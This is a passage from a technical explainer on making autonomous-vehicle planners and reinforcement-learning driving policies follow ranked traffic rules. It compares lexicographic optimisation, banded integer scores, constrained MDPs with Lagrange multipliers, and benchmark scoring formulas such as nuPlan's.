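On the blocked street, with collisions ranked above progress and progress above the lane, the planner first finds that a collision is avoidable and drops the trajectory that hits the car. The lowest progress violation among the remaining trajectories is 1, so the planner eliminates waiting. Of the three trajectories that pass, the one that returns to the lane breaks the lane rule least.

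The scheme requires no weights, but the planner must solve one problem per rule, each with one more constraint than the last. The frozen values also leave very little room to reduce violations of lower rules. Halder and colleagues give the example of two trajectories with violations (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The scheme must choose the first because its violation of the higher rule is 0.001 smaller, even though its violation of the lower rule is far larger.

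### Relaxing rules from the bottom up

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) enforces every rule as a hard constraint, using control barrier functions, and relaxes rules only when no solution exists. The rules are grouped into ranked classes. In one example, comfort is at the bottom, lane keeping and the speed limit share the middle, and avoiding collisions is at the top. The software first tries to satisfy every rule. If that fails, it relaxes comfort alone, then the middle class alone, then both, then the collision rule alone, and so on until a solution exists.

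To relax a rule, the software gives its constraint some slack $\delta_i$ and adds a penalty $p_i\delta_i^2$ to the objective, with a larger $p_i$ for rules in higher classes. Afterwards it checks which relaxed rules needed slack and counts only those as broken.

With $N$ classes, the software has to try $2^N$ subsets in the worst case. That is 8 attempts for three classes, 128 for seven, and 4,096 for 12 rules that each have their own rank. In each attempt, the software solves a small optimisation problem for every time step of the drive, and each problem usually takes less than 0.01 seconds. For a drive of 50 time steps, at 0.01 seconds per step, 4,096 attempts would take about 34 minutes. Most searches would end much earlier because the software tries the mildest relaxations first, but grouping rules into a few classes still matters more for this method than for any of the others.

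The method follows the ranking less strictly than its description suggests. When the software relaxes two classes at once, the weights $p_i$ determine how much it relaxes each, so it can violate the higher class slightly more if that reduces violations of the lower one enough. Each small optimisation also covers only the current moment, so the vehicle may reach a position from which it can't keep a rule that it could have kept by braking earlier. The software will then relax that rule.

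In one test scene, which resembles the blocked street, a parked car stands in the way and a pedestrian has just got out of it. The vehicle could not keep every rule, but relaxing the minimum speed was enough, and it stopped behind the parked car. This was the best trajectory under the ranking, but Xiao and colleagues remark that it might not be desirable, and they relax lane keeping and comfort as well. The vehicle then passed the car, with violation scores of 0.058 for lane keeping and 0.359 for minimum speed, on a scale from 0 to 1. If they want vehicles to pass in such cases, they should change the ranking, because the software on the road will not relax the extra rules by itself.

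The researchers also use the method to judge trajectories from other sources. A trajectory fails if the software can find a better one under the ranking. In one scene, a hand-drawn trajectory broke only the minimum-speed rule, with a score of 0.682, but failed because the software found one with a lower score of 0.539. A regulator could use such a test on a manufacturer's planner without knowing how the planner works. The test would currently fail even a trajectory that is only slightly worse than the software's best, so they suggest adding a "provisional pass" for such cases.

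### Weights that grow fast enough

The rewards of 4, 2 and 1 in the graph search suggest a way to avoid both the sequence of problems and the list of subsets. Veer and colleagues develop it for continuous trajectories in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*. They rank trajectories by which rules they keep. With $N$ rules, where rule 1 is the most important, the rank is

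$$r = 2^N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} 2^{N-i}\,\text{step}(\rho_i)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the robustness of rule $i$, and the step function is 1 if the trajectory keeps the rule and 0 if it breaks it. Rank 1 is the best. With three rules, a trajectory that keeps rules 1 and 3 has rank $8 - 4 - 1 = 3$.

The rank itself gives an optimiser nothing to choose between trajectories that keep the same rules. The reward therefore adds the average robustness:

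$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a^{N-i+1}\,\text{step}(\rho_i) + \frac{\rho_i}{N}\right)$$

If $a$ is greater than 2 and every $\rho_i$ lies between $-a/2$ and $a/2$, a trajectory with a better rank always receives a higher reward. To see why, take two trajectories that agree on the rules above rule $k$, and suppose that only one of them keeps rule $k$. That trajectory gains $a^{N-k+1}$. The other can gain at most the sum of all the lower weights, which is

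$$a^{N-k} + \dots + a = \frac{a\,(a^{N-k}-1)}{a-1}$$

Since $a-1$ is greater than 1, this sum is at most $a^{N-k+1} - a$. The trajectory that keeps rule $k$ therefore leads by at least $a$, before the average is added.

Veer and colleagues use $a = 2.01$, which gives weights of 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 for three rules. The weighted steps add up as follows.

| Rank | Rules kept | Reward without the average |
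|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 14.17 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 12.16 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 10.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 8.12 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 6.05 |
| 6 | 2 | 4.04 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.01 |
| 8 | none | 0 |

The critical comparison is between ranks 4 and 5. Obeying only the top rule (rank 4) earns 8.12, while obeying only the other two (rank 5) earns 4.04 + 2.01 = 6.05. With $a = 1.5$, the weights would be 3.38, 2.25 and 1.5, so obeying the two lower rules would earn 3.75, more than the 3.38 for obeying the top one. The average can't change the order of the rows, because neighbouring rows differ by at least 2.01. The average could differ by that much only between a trajectory that breaks all three rules as badly as possible and one that obeys all three by the greatest possible margin.

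Xiao and colleagues' software would also relax three classes of rules in this order. The reward simply lets an optimiser search towards the top of the table without trying the rows one by one.

The drawback is that the reward hardly depends on how serious a breach is. Once a collision is unavoidable, reducing its severity can raise the reward by about a third of a point, while obeying even the lowest-ranked rule adds two points. A car with this reward would therefore keep to the speed limit rather than soften an impact. Censi and colleagues' rulebook would favor the softer impact, because it ranks plans first by how much they violate the top rule.

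### Making the reward smooth

A step function is flat on both sides of a jump, so an optimiser can't use its slope to choose a direction. Veer and colleagues replace it with a sigmoid, a very steep S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 around zero robustness. They also divide each robustness value by a scale chosen for the rule, then squeeze the result into the range from −1 to 1.

The proof covers the step function but not the smooth version, which can rank trajectories wrongly in close cases. Suppose one trajectory satisfies the top rule by only 0.02 and clearly breaks the other two. With the researchers' setting, the sigmoid gives it 65% of the top weight, or 5.24. Another trajectory breaks the top rule by 0.02 and clearly satisfies the other two. It gets 35% of the top weight plus the two lower weights, for a total of 8.93, so it ranks higher. If the scale for the top rule were 5 metres,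 a margin of 0.02 would be 10 centimetres. A designer can guard against this error by building a safety margin into the rule, as the researchers do when they keep the car out of a 10-by-4-metre box around other vehicles.

Far from zero, the sigmoid is almost as flat as the step, and the reward has many local maxima. The planner therefore works in two stages:

1. It combines two accelerations (5 m/s² forwards or backwards) with three steering angles, and holds each of the six combinations for two time steps. Five such choices in a row give $6^5$ = 7,776 candidate trajectories. A graphics card scores them all, and the planner takes the best in less than 0.04 seconds.
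2. It improves that trajectory with ten steps of a standard gradient method.

The vehicle carries out the first step of the plan, and the planner starts again. A plan took about 0.09 seconds on average in the road scenes and about 0.105 seconds at intersections, which allows 7 to 10 plans a second. The settings were the same in every scene. Planning time barely varied because the planner always solves two problems, no matter how many rules conflict. The planner may miss the best trajectory because its gradient method finds only the nearest local optimum. The tests gave the planner the other vehicles' future movements, which a real vehicle has to predict.

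### Why graded violations have no exact score

Veer and colleagues' reward works because each rule is either kept or broken. If the planner should also compare amounts of violation, rule by rule, no weights are large enough, because for any weight, some difference on the higher rule is small enough to be outweighed by a difference on the lower one. In the example with violations of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), the higher rule needs a weight above 98,000 to outweigh the difference of 98 on the lower rule. If the higher violations differed by a ten-thousandth instead of a thousandth, it would need a weight above 980,000.

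More complicated formulas don't help either, according to a result that Halder and colleagues take from the economist Gérard Debreu. Suppose there are two rules, and some function gives every pair of violations a number in lexicographic order. For each value $x$ of the higher violation, the pairs $(x, 0)$ and $(x, 1)$ would get different numbers, with a gap between them. The gaps for different values of $x$ couldn't overlap, because every pair with the smaller $x$ must come first. Each gap contains a fraction, so every real number $x$ would have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so the function can't exist.

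The impossibility comes from treating every tiny difference as decisive, which is undesirable in a traffic rule anyway. Halder and colleagues remove it by sorting violations into a finite number of numbered bands. Band 0 means that the trajectory keeps the rule, higher bands mean worse violations, and the last band has no upper limit. Because there are finitely many bands, there are only finitely many cases, and these can always be numbered in order.

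### Packing the bands into one integer

The numbering gives each rule its own group of binary digits, with the most important rule on the left. A rule with $m$ bands of violation needs $\lceil \log_2(m+1) \rceil$ digits. On the blocked street, collisions have one band, progress has six and the lane has three, so they need one, three and two digits. Progress must shift two places to the left to make room for the lane, and collisions must shift five. The score is therefore

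$$s = 32\,c_{collision} + 4\,c_{progress} + c_{lane}$$

where each $c$ is a band number. The five trajectories score as follows.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Binary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the car and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| Pass the car without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| Pass, get furthest ahead, do not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
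| Stay in the lane and avoid the car | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Stay in the lane and hit the car | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

The vehicle passes and returns. The worst trajectory without a collision would score 6 × 4 + 3 = 27, less than the 32 for a collision alone. If every rule had only one band, the score would be Veer and colleagues' rank minus one, so the bands extend their ranking to reflect how badly rules are broken as well as which ones are.

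Bands can also reverse the order an exact comparison would give, sometimes intentionally. Of the three trajectories that pass, one gets slightly further ahead than the others, so an exact comparison would choose it even though it ends up furthest from the lane. All three fall into the same progress band, so the choice depends on the lane rule.

To see how much this distorts the result, Halder and colleagues built a simple problem with eight ranked rules, for which they could compute the exact optimum. In one case, the banded solution broke the second rule more than necessary and so kept the third, which the exact solution broke. Finer bands reduced such differences. With an average of at least five bands per rule, spreading the bands evenly worked better than giving more to the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked rules.

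### How well it works in traffic

The score jumps from one integer to the next, so gradient methods don't work. Halder and colleagues instead use a sampling method that starts from a guess at the steering and acceleration, tries 1,000 random variations, and moves the guess towards those with the lowest scores. It does this 20 times, with smaller and fewer variations each time, and returns the best trajectory it has found. A three-second plan requires simulating about 11,000 trajectories.

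They tested the planner with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 recorded or simulated scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection of planning problems. The top two rules, on the vehicle's physical limits and on collisions, had one band each, and the other ten had 31 each. The score therefore has 52 binary digits, and a collision weighs about a quadrillion times as much as one band of lateness. The number of bands determines this weight, which few engineers would arrive at by trial and error.

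| | Single score | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average solving time | 0.38 s | 4.9 s |
| Scenes without a feasible solution | none reported | 51.3% |

In the scenes that both methods solved, their plans were almost equally good. The ratio of the times is about what one would expect from solving 12 problems instead of one. The preemptive scheme's failures may come from how the researchers ran it. They used their own sampling method and enforced the frozen values by discarding every sample that missed them, so with several values frozen, there may have been no samples left. A solver that handles constraints directly might fail less often, although it would struggle with rules as irregular as these.

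The planner also produces a plan only every 0.38 seconds, which is slow for a vehicle that should replan at every 0.2-second time step. The researchers measured this on a powerful workstation and have not yet tested the planner on a real vehicle. In the simulated intersection with the ambulance, another driver cut in just as the vehicle was about to cross, and the planner braked hard and then followed the other car. The ranking calls for hard braking here because comfort is eleventh of the 12 rules.

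The score ranks trajectories correctly, but the sampling method scores only the ones it tries, so it may miss the best one. The vehicle may then break a rule that it could have kept. With the same number of samples, the method did at least as well as each of five other solvers in 74% to 93% of the scenes, so at least one of them beat it in about a quarter of the scenes.

Someone also has to choose the bands, and that choice can determine which manoeuvre the planner selects. Suppose two trajectories have progress violations of 6.9 and 7.1. A band edge at 7 separates them, so the planner chooses between them on progress. If the edge is at 7.2 instead, both fall in the same band and the planner chooses using the lane rule.

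The order of the rules remains the most important choice. The list of 12 rules ranks staying in the lane sixth and keeping to the schedule last, so the same planner would wait behind the broken-down car.

### A scalar reward that carries out a ranking

A planner can therefore follow a ranking by minimising a single weighted sum. The weights 32, 4 and 1 look like those of any other reward function, but they follow from the order of the rules and the number of bands, so they need no tuning and no adjustment when the traffic changes.

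The method also handles the case where a vehicle may go up to 1 metre over the line, for which no fixed weights on delay and distance worked. The limit ranks above delay and has one band for exceeding it. Delay has seven bands, the first six of them 10 seconds wide, so it needs three binary digits, and exceeding the limit has a weight of 8. Waiting for 60 seconds scores 6, the close pass, with a 45-second delay, scores 5, and the wide pass scores 8 + 1 = 9. The vehicle chooses the close pass, as it would under a hard limit, but it would still have a plan if every trajectory exceeded the limit.

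An inspector can also work out the violations from the score. A score of 48 is 1 100 00 in binary, which means a collision, a progress violation in band 4 and no departure from the lane. This doesn't work with an ordinary weighted total, because many combinations of violations add up to the same number.

Changing a single weight destroys these properties. The passenger's "faster" setting, which doubles the weight on progress, would raise it from 4 to 8. Waiting then scores 40, while a trajectory that hits something but makes full progress and stays in its lane scores 32, so the planner ranks a collision as better than a delay even though the collision rule hasn't changed. If passengers are to have any influence, they should instead choose between complete rankings, or between sets of bands, from which the software computes new weights.

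Averaging the score over uncertain outcomes causes a similar problem. A 5% chance of a collision adds 0.05 × 32 = 1.6 to the expected score, while a certain lane departure in band 3 adds 3. A planner that minimised the expected score would therefore risk the collision to stay in its lane. Halder and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every other road user keeps a constant velocity, so each trajectory has only one outcome. A planner that considers several outcomes could average the violations of each rule first, then sort the averages into bands and pack them.

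## Training a driving policy under rule constraints and penalties

Reinforcement learning necessarily averages over uncertain outcomes. Training raises the mean total reward over many simulated drives, so an event that happens once in a million drives has only a millionth of its full effect. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016), published a year before the same team's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model, argues that a penalty large enough to deter accidents makes the rewards too noisy to learn from.

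### Rare accidents and very large penalties

Suppose a policy is learning to overtake. It receives a reward of 1 for completing the manoeuvre, −1 for staying behind and $-r$ for an accident. A careful policy completes 80% of its attempts and never crashes, so its average reward is 0.6. A reckless policy completes 90% and crashes once in a thousand attempts. Its average is about 0.7 if $r$ is 100, so training favours it, but about −0.2 if $r$ is 1,000. An accident with probability $p$ lowers the average by $pr$, so $r$ must be much larger than $1/p$ to keep the accident rate below $p$.

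For penalties of this size, the variance of the total reward $R$ is at least roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \approx p\,r^2$$

because accidents alone contribute $pr^2$ to the mean of the squared reward, and the square of the mean is small by comparison. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest $p = 10^{-9}$ as a target. If $r$ is ten times $1/p$, the variance is $10^{11}$ and the standard deviation about 316,000, while the rewards for all accident-free drives differ by at most 2. Estimating the mean with a standard error of 0.1 would take ten trillion drives. A single accident would appear only once in a billion drives on average. At 25 seconds per drive, the length of their own example, that is almost 800 years of driving.

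Subtracting a baseline, such as the typical reward, from the result of each drive is a common way to reduce noise, but it doesn't solve this problem because the algorithm has to estimate the baseline from the same noisy rewards.

The argument is much weaker for ordinary traffic rules. If a developer wants a policy to cross solid lines on fewer than 1% of drives, a penalty of 500 may be enough. The variance is then about 2,500, and the same accuracy takes 250,000 drives, which is feasible in a simulator.

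### Learned desires and fixed constraints

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take safety out of the learning problem. They train a network to output what they call *desires*: a target speed, a position across the road in half-lane steps, and a label for each nearby vehicle. The label specifies whether the planner should give way to that vehicle, go first or keep clear of its path.

A non-learned planner turns the desires into a cost function. If the label is "give way", for example, a trajectory incurs a cost unless it reaches the point where the paths cross at least half a second after the other vehicle. The planner minimises the total cost under hard constraints that keep the vehicle on the roadway and away from the predicted positions of other vehicles. These constraints apply whatever the network outputs, so the reward can be based mainly on progress and comfort, without an enormous penalty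 for accidents.

The team demonstrated the method on a double merge, where vehicles arrive from two sides and some must cross to the other side within about 100 metres. They used proprietary software, published videos but no collision rates, and call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. As with other hard limits, the guarantee depends on accurate predictions of what other vehicles will do.

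### Limits on an average

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the rule inside the training but separate from the reward. If $r$ is now the reward at each step, $c$ the cost of breaking the rule and $d$ the limit, the task is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less. The usual solution method adjusts a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ during training:

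1. Train the policy for a while on the combined reward $r - \lambda c$.
2. Run it and measure the average cost per trip, $\hat{C}$.
3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat{C} - d))$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and start again.

Suppose $c$ counts the seconds a vehicle spends over a solid line, the limit is 2 seconds per trip, the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 1 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1. If the trips average 5 seconds, $\lambda$ rises to 1.3. If the next batch averages 1 second, it falls to 1.2. The developer sets the limit, and the algorithm searches for the penalty weight that meets it. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, warn that this back-and-forth is hard to manage and often makes training oscillate.

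Separating the cost from the reward removes the need for an enormous $r$, but checking that accidents happen less than once in a billion drives still requires data from billions of drives.

The limit also applies only to the average. A policy that stays in its lane on nine trips and spends 20 seconds on the wrong side on the tenth meets the limit of 2 seconds per trip. Training can exploit this on the blocked street, where the best single trajectory under a limit of 1 metre over the line was the close pass, which took 45 seconds. If the limit applies to the average, a policy does better by choosing at random, with equal probability, between waiting for 60 seconds and passing widely, which takes it 2 metres over the line with a delay of 5 seconds. It averages 1 metre over the line and 32.5 seconds of delay, but every vehicle that passes goes twice as far over the line as the rule allows.

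The dual problem's best bound for this street is also 32.5 seconds, 12.5 seconds below the delay of the close pass. Randomly mixing trajectories eliminates that gap.

### When the right multiplier doesn't give the right policy

Even with no gap, finding the right multiplier and training on the combined reward can fail. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. In driving terms, a robotaxi serves two districts, $R_1$ and $R_2$, joined by a road, $R_0$. From the road it must enter one of the districts at the next step. In a district it can stay or return to the road. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each district and otherwise as much time as possible on the road.

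The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step. The vehicle then spends a third of its time in each place. In the weighted version, the reward is 1 for each step on the road, $\lambda_1$ for each step in the first district and $\lambda_2$ for each step in the second.

| Weights | Best policy for the weighted reward |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | return to the road at every second step, which leaves too little time for the districts |
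| $\lambda_1$ above 1 and above $\lambda_2$ | stay in the first district forever |
| $\lambda_2$ above 1 and above $\lambda_1$ | stay in the second district forever |
| Both exactly 1 | any policy, since every step earns 1 |

The required policy maximises the weighted reward only in the last row, and there every other policy does too. The duality gap is nevertheless zero. If $V_0$, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the shares of time in the three places, the Lagrangian with both weights at 1 is

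$$V_0 + \left(V_1 - \tfrac13\right) + \left(V_2 - \tfrac13\right) = 1 - \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$$

for every policy, and a third is also the largest share of time that the vehicle can lawfully spend on the road. The multipliers therefore give the correct value of the best policy without identifying the policy. The coin toss on the blocked street has the same problem. At 27.5 seconds per metre, waiting and the wide pass both cost 60, so a policy that always passes widely scores as well as one that does so half the time.

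Ties for the highest weighted reward are probably common. A problem with constraints often needs a random policy. Without constraints, some deterministic policy always maximizes the weighted reward, so a random policy can also maximize it only if several policies tie.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making the multipliers part of the state. They train one policy that takes $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ as inputs and learns the best response to any values. On the road, the software keeps updating the multipliers. When the vehicle has spent too little time in the first district, $\lambda_1$ rises until the policy keeps the vehicle there. None of the behaviors the policy switches between meets the requirements alone, but the shares of time converge to a third each.

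The vehicle provably meets every limit in the long run if some policy stays strictly within all of them. In a larger test, a simulated agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met these minimums in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps. Ordinary multiplier training also switched between policies but had to relearn the policy each time. In one run, the policy changed about 8,000 rounds of training after the multiplier's value had warranted the change. A developer who stops such training at an arbitrary moment may install a policy that breaks the limit.

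The updated multiplier in effect records how far the vehicle has fallen behind on each requirement. This works well for a duty to serve two districts but badly for traffic law. If the limit concerned solid lines, a vehicle that had kept to its lane all morning would face a smaller penalty for crossing one in the afternoon. The multiplier can't fall below zero, which limits the credit a vehicle can build up, but the law gives no credit at all for past compliance.

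### Limits on a trip or a state

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) compare several kinds of limit in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*. The table applies these limits to two invented fleets, with a threshold of 2 seconds over the line. In fleet A, nine trips in ten have no violation, and the tenth has 20 seconds over the line. In fleet B, every trip has 2.1 seconds over the line.

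| Quantity to limit | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time over the line | 2 s | 2.1 s |
| Share of trips above 2 seconds | 10% | 100% |
| Average excess above 2 seconds | 1.8 s | 0.1 s |
| Worst trip | 20 s | 2.1 s |

A standard CMDP with a limit of 2 seconds accepts fleet A and rejects fleet B, although most people would probably rather share the road with fleet B. A regulator who cares about long violations should limit the violation time on the worst trip or the average excess.

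To enforce such limits, Jiang and colleagues add the violation so far to the state, so that the policy can take into account how much of its allowance remains. A trip within the limit incurs no penalty. A trip whose total violation $D$ exceeds the limit $c_{max}$ loses $\lambda D$. With an infinite $\lambda$, no trip exceeds the limit. To keep the share of offending trips below $\alpha$, it is enough to choose

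$$\lambda \ge \frac{\Psi^* - \overline{\Psi}}{\alpha\, c_{max}}$$

where $\Psi^*$ is the best average reward without any limit, and $\overline{\Psi}$ is the best that a policy can earn if it never exceeds the limit. If these are 100 and 90, the limit is 2 seconds and $\alpha$ is 1%, then $\lambda$ must be 500 per second. Each offending trip loses at least 1,000. Breaking the limit can raise the average reward by at most 10, so it can't pay on more than 1% of trips. For a share of one in a billion, the formula gives a penalty weight of 5 billion per second, and the problem of rare accidents returns.

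A CMDP can also enforce a rule on every trip if its cost limit is zero. A cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero on every trip, leaving aside events with zero probability. But the measured cost can then never fall below the limit, so the multiplier can never decrease, and high costs early in training raise it permanently. The guarantee of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because no policy can have a cost strictly below zero.

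A finer method gives each state its own multiplier. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023) train a network to output this multiplier, $\lambda(s)$, for motorway driving. The multiplier should be zero where the vehicle is safe, positive on the boundary of the safe region, and extremely large where the vehicle can no longer meet the constraint. The cost comes from a safety index that combines the distance to another vehicle with the speed at which the gap is closing. The index must fall at the next step if the vehicle is unsafe, and once the vehicle is safe it must stay safe.

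Fischer and colleagues use the learned policy to propose a trajectory, which an optimiser then improves. The optimiser has its own collision constraints, which it can relax for a penalty. An optimiser that always starts from its previous plan tends to stay close to it, so it may keep following a slow lorry when overtaking would be better. The learned proposal can lead it to overtake instead. They report that the combination was safer and performed better than either alone.

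### Constrained training against fixed penalties

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these approaches at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. The standard reward subtracts 50 for a collision, adds 50 for arriving, and includes smaller terms for smoothness, progress and distance from other vehicles. The table gives percentages of drives. A violation is a drive that ended in a safety-critical failure such as a collision or a breach of a traffic rule. The last column comes from a harder test with left turns through denser traffic.

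| Method | Arrived | Stalled | Violation | Violation, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalties | 75.4 | 3.5 | 21.1 | 35.3 |
| One multiplier | 74.5 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 23.1 |
| A multiplier for each state | 64.4 | 22.1 | 13.6 | 22.3 |
| Safety layer, linear correction | 77.3 | 0.2 | 22.5 | 36.1 |
| Safety layer, repeated correction | 88.5 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 16.5 |
| New method | 92.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 7.9 |

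Replacing fixed penalties with a multiplier cut the violation rate by almost nine percentage points, but the number of vehicles that arrived did not rise, because more of them stalled. Even the reduction in violations is uncertain, since the violation rate under fixed penalties had a standard deviation of 10.7 points. Using a separate multiplier for each state did no better here than using a single one.

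A *safety layer* corrects each action after the policy chooses it. The version using a linear approximation of the constraints had slightly more violations than the policy with no safety layer, which Li and colleagues attribute to the approximation. The version that corrected the action in repeated steps halved the violations without stalling.

Their own method changes both the training and the correction. Five networks predict the whole distribution of future rewards, and the policy maximises the average of the worst quarter instead of the overall mean. A control barrier function then corrects the action, using a constraint that loosens when the predicted outcomes are fairly certain and tightens when the networks disagree or the outcomes vary widely. This method had by far the fewest violations, but about one drive in 22 still failed. The barrier function assumes that other vehicles keep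 a constant velocity, and loosening its constraint weakens its guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues try to avoid the tuning problem by changing how the training algorithm combines progress and safety. At each update, the algorithm computes two directions for changing the policy, one that improves the reward and one that improves safety. Suppose these are $(2, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Their sum, $(1, 1)$, improves the reward but leaves safety unchanged. The algorithm searches near this sum for the direction that most improves whichever goal gains less. With their settings, it would choose about $(0.75, 2.25)$, which improves both equally.

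In simulated multi-lane traffic, more vehicles arrived and fewer collided than when the same algorithm ran without this step, and constraint violations were close to zero. But the sum at the centre of the search still has a fixed weight of 1, and the designers also chose the size of each safety cost. They set it at 400 for leaving the driving area and 100 for a collision, a ratio that few people would defend.

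### Formal rules as the training signal

None of these costs comes from a formalised traffic rule. *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Qin, 2023) built a prioritised rulebook into the reward, so that a simulated car could briefly break a lower-priority rule when the situation called for it. The car drove better than one trained without the rulebook, but Qin set the coefficients by hand and questioned how well the method would work with more rules or at higher speeds.

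Huang and colleagues use rules to look beyond the end of the plan. Suppose an autonomous vehicle on a German motorway is overtaking a long lorry and approaching a no-overtaking sign. At 90 km/h, a 2-second plan covers 50 metres. When the sign comes within that range, the vehicle may be beside the lorry with no room to return to the right-hand lane, even though every earlier plan complied with the rule.

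Many reinforcement learning methods train two networks. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* predicts the total future reward from a given state. Huang and colleagues replace the actor with an ordinary planner, which generates feasible candidate trajectories and picks the one with the lowest cost. They train the critic with the robustness of a traffic rule as the reward. The planner subtracts the critic's prediction from the cost of a trajectory, so states that usually lead to a later violation result in a higher cost. A person can still inspect the candidates and the other cost terms.

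The researchers trained a separate critic for each of three rules: keep a safe distance, move to the right-hand lane at a no-overtaking sign, and don't drive faster than traffic on the left. They used 100 recorded motorway scenes and added the signs by hand. They also had to add a reward for progress. Without it, the critic rated states near the destination as worse because the vehicle had few steps left to collect rewards.

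For a sign at 300 metres, the non-learning planner's rating of the left-hand lane dropped at 250 metres, where it detected the sign. The critic's rating began to fall at about 230 metres, and earlier in the left-hand lane than in the right. Reacting about 20 metres sooner gives the vehicle an extra 0.8 seconds at 90 km/h. The critic for the third rule remained unreliable because that rule depends on how several vehicles interact.

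This evidence consists of training curves and maps of the critics' ratings. It includes no count of violations on the road, so it doesn't show that the vehicle breaks fewer rules. Huang and colleagues also rank the three rules, with safe distance first, but a planner that uses several critics has to take a weighted sum of their outputs. Unless someone chooses the weights with the care described for ranked rules, the two lower rules could together outweigh the first.

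The system in *Learning to Explain While Planning* puts rules into the training of a *diffusion planner*. Such a planner starts from random noise and refines it into a trajectory, after learning from human driving what trajectories look like. The researchers took a trained planner and continued its training with an additional penalty:

$$L = L_{imitation} + 0.004 \sum_i w_i \tilde{J}_i$$

Here $\tilde{J}_i$ is the penalty for breaking rule $i$, divided by its recent average size so that no rule dominates merely because its values are larger. The weights are 2.5 for collisions, 1.5 for progress, 0.8 each for lanes, speed and comfort, and 0.5 for the vehicle's physical limits. Progress gets nearly twice the weight of staying in the lane or obeying the speed limit. There is no term for traffic lights.

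They tested it on difficult scenes in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Version | Overall score | Collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 68.9 | 87.0 | 92.7 |
| Further training without rules | 69.2 | 88.4 | 90.4 |
| Further training with rules | 70.6 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
| The same, costs not rescaled | 67.8 | 85.1 | 93.4 |
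| Collision penalty applied only while planning | 59.9 | 76.7 | 96.0 |

The second row is the fair comparison. The rules improved the collision score by 3.7 points and barely reduced progress, since most of the lost progress came from the additional training. Without rescaling, the same nominal weights made the planner worse than the original, which shows that such weights mean little without knowing the typical size of each cost. The researchers list the fixed weights as a limitation and didn't compare them with multipliers.

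### Scores that multiply

The overall score in that table is neither a plain sum nor a constraint. nuPlan multiplies a weighted average by several gates:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \prod_j g_j \times \frac{5P + 5T + 4V + 2K}{16}$$

$P$ stands for progress, $T$ for time to collision, $V$ for compliance with the speed limit and $K$ for comfort, each between 0 and 1. A gate $g_j$ is 0 after a serious failure such as a collision, which makes the whole score 0. NAVSIM, a related benchmark that scores plans of a few seconds, multiplies gates for collisions and for leaving the drivable area by $(5P + 5T + 2K)/12$. Its original score omits speed limits and traffic lights, but a later version adds gates for traffic lights and driving direction.

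A gate works like a top-ranked rule, because no amount of progress makes up for a zero. Rules that are averaged into the score can still be traded off against one another and against progress. In nuPlan, ignoring the speed limit completely lowers the score by 25 points, as much as losing 80% of the progress.

Under these exchange rates, a less careful planner can score higher. On nuPlan's standard validation scenes, the rule-trained diffusion planner had fewer collisions and better speed compliance than the original, but its overall score was lower (81.4 versus 82.7). The researchers attribute this to lower progress (94.9 versus 96.6).

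PDM-Closed, a planner with no learning, does very well on this score. It starts from a standard formula for following the car ahead, generates several candidate trajectories, simulates each one and picks the best by criteria close to the benchmark's own. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 92.8 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 92.1 when they reacted. Replaying the human driver's own trajectory scored 93.5 in the first setting, so the benchmark has little room to distinguish a good planner from an excellent one.

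### Training on a multiplied reward

Jaeger and colleagues train a policy on a reward with the same structure. At each step $t$ it is

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the vehicle completed in that step. Each factor $p_{i,t}$ is 1 if the vehicle keeps a rule such as the speed limit and smaller if it breaks it. A collision or running a red light ends the drive, so the vehicle forfeits the rest of the route, and $T$ subtracts one more point. Only 100 points are available on any route.

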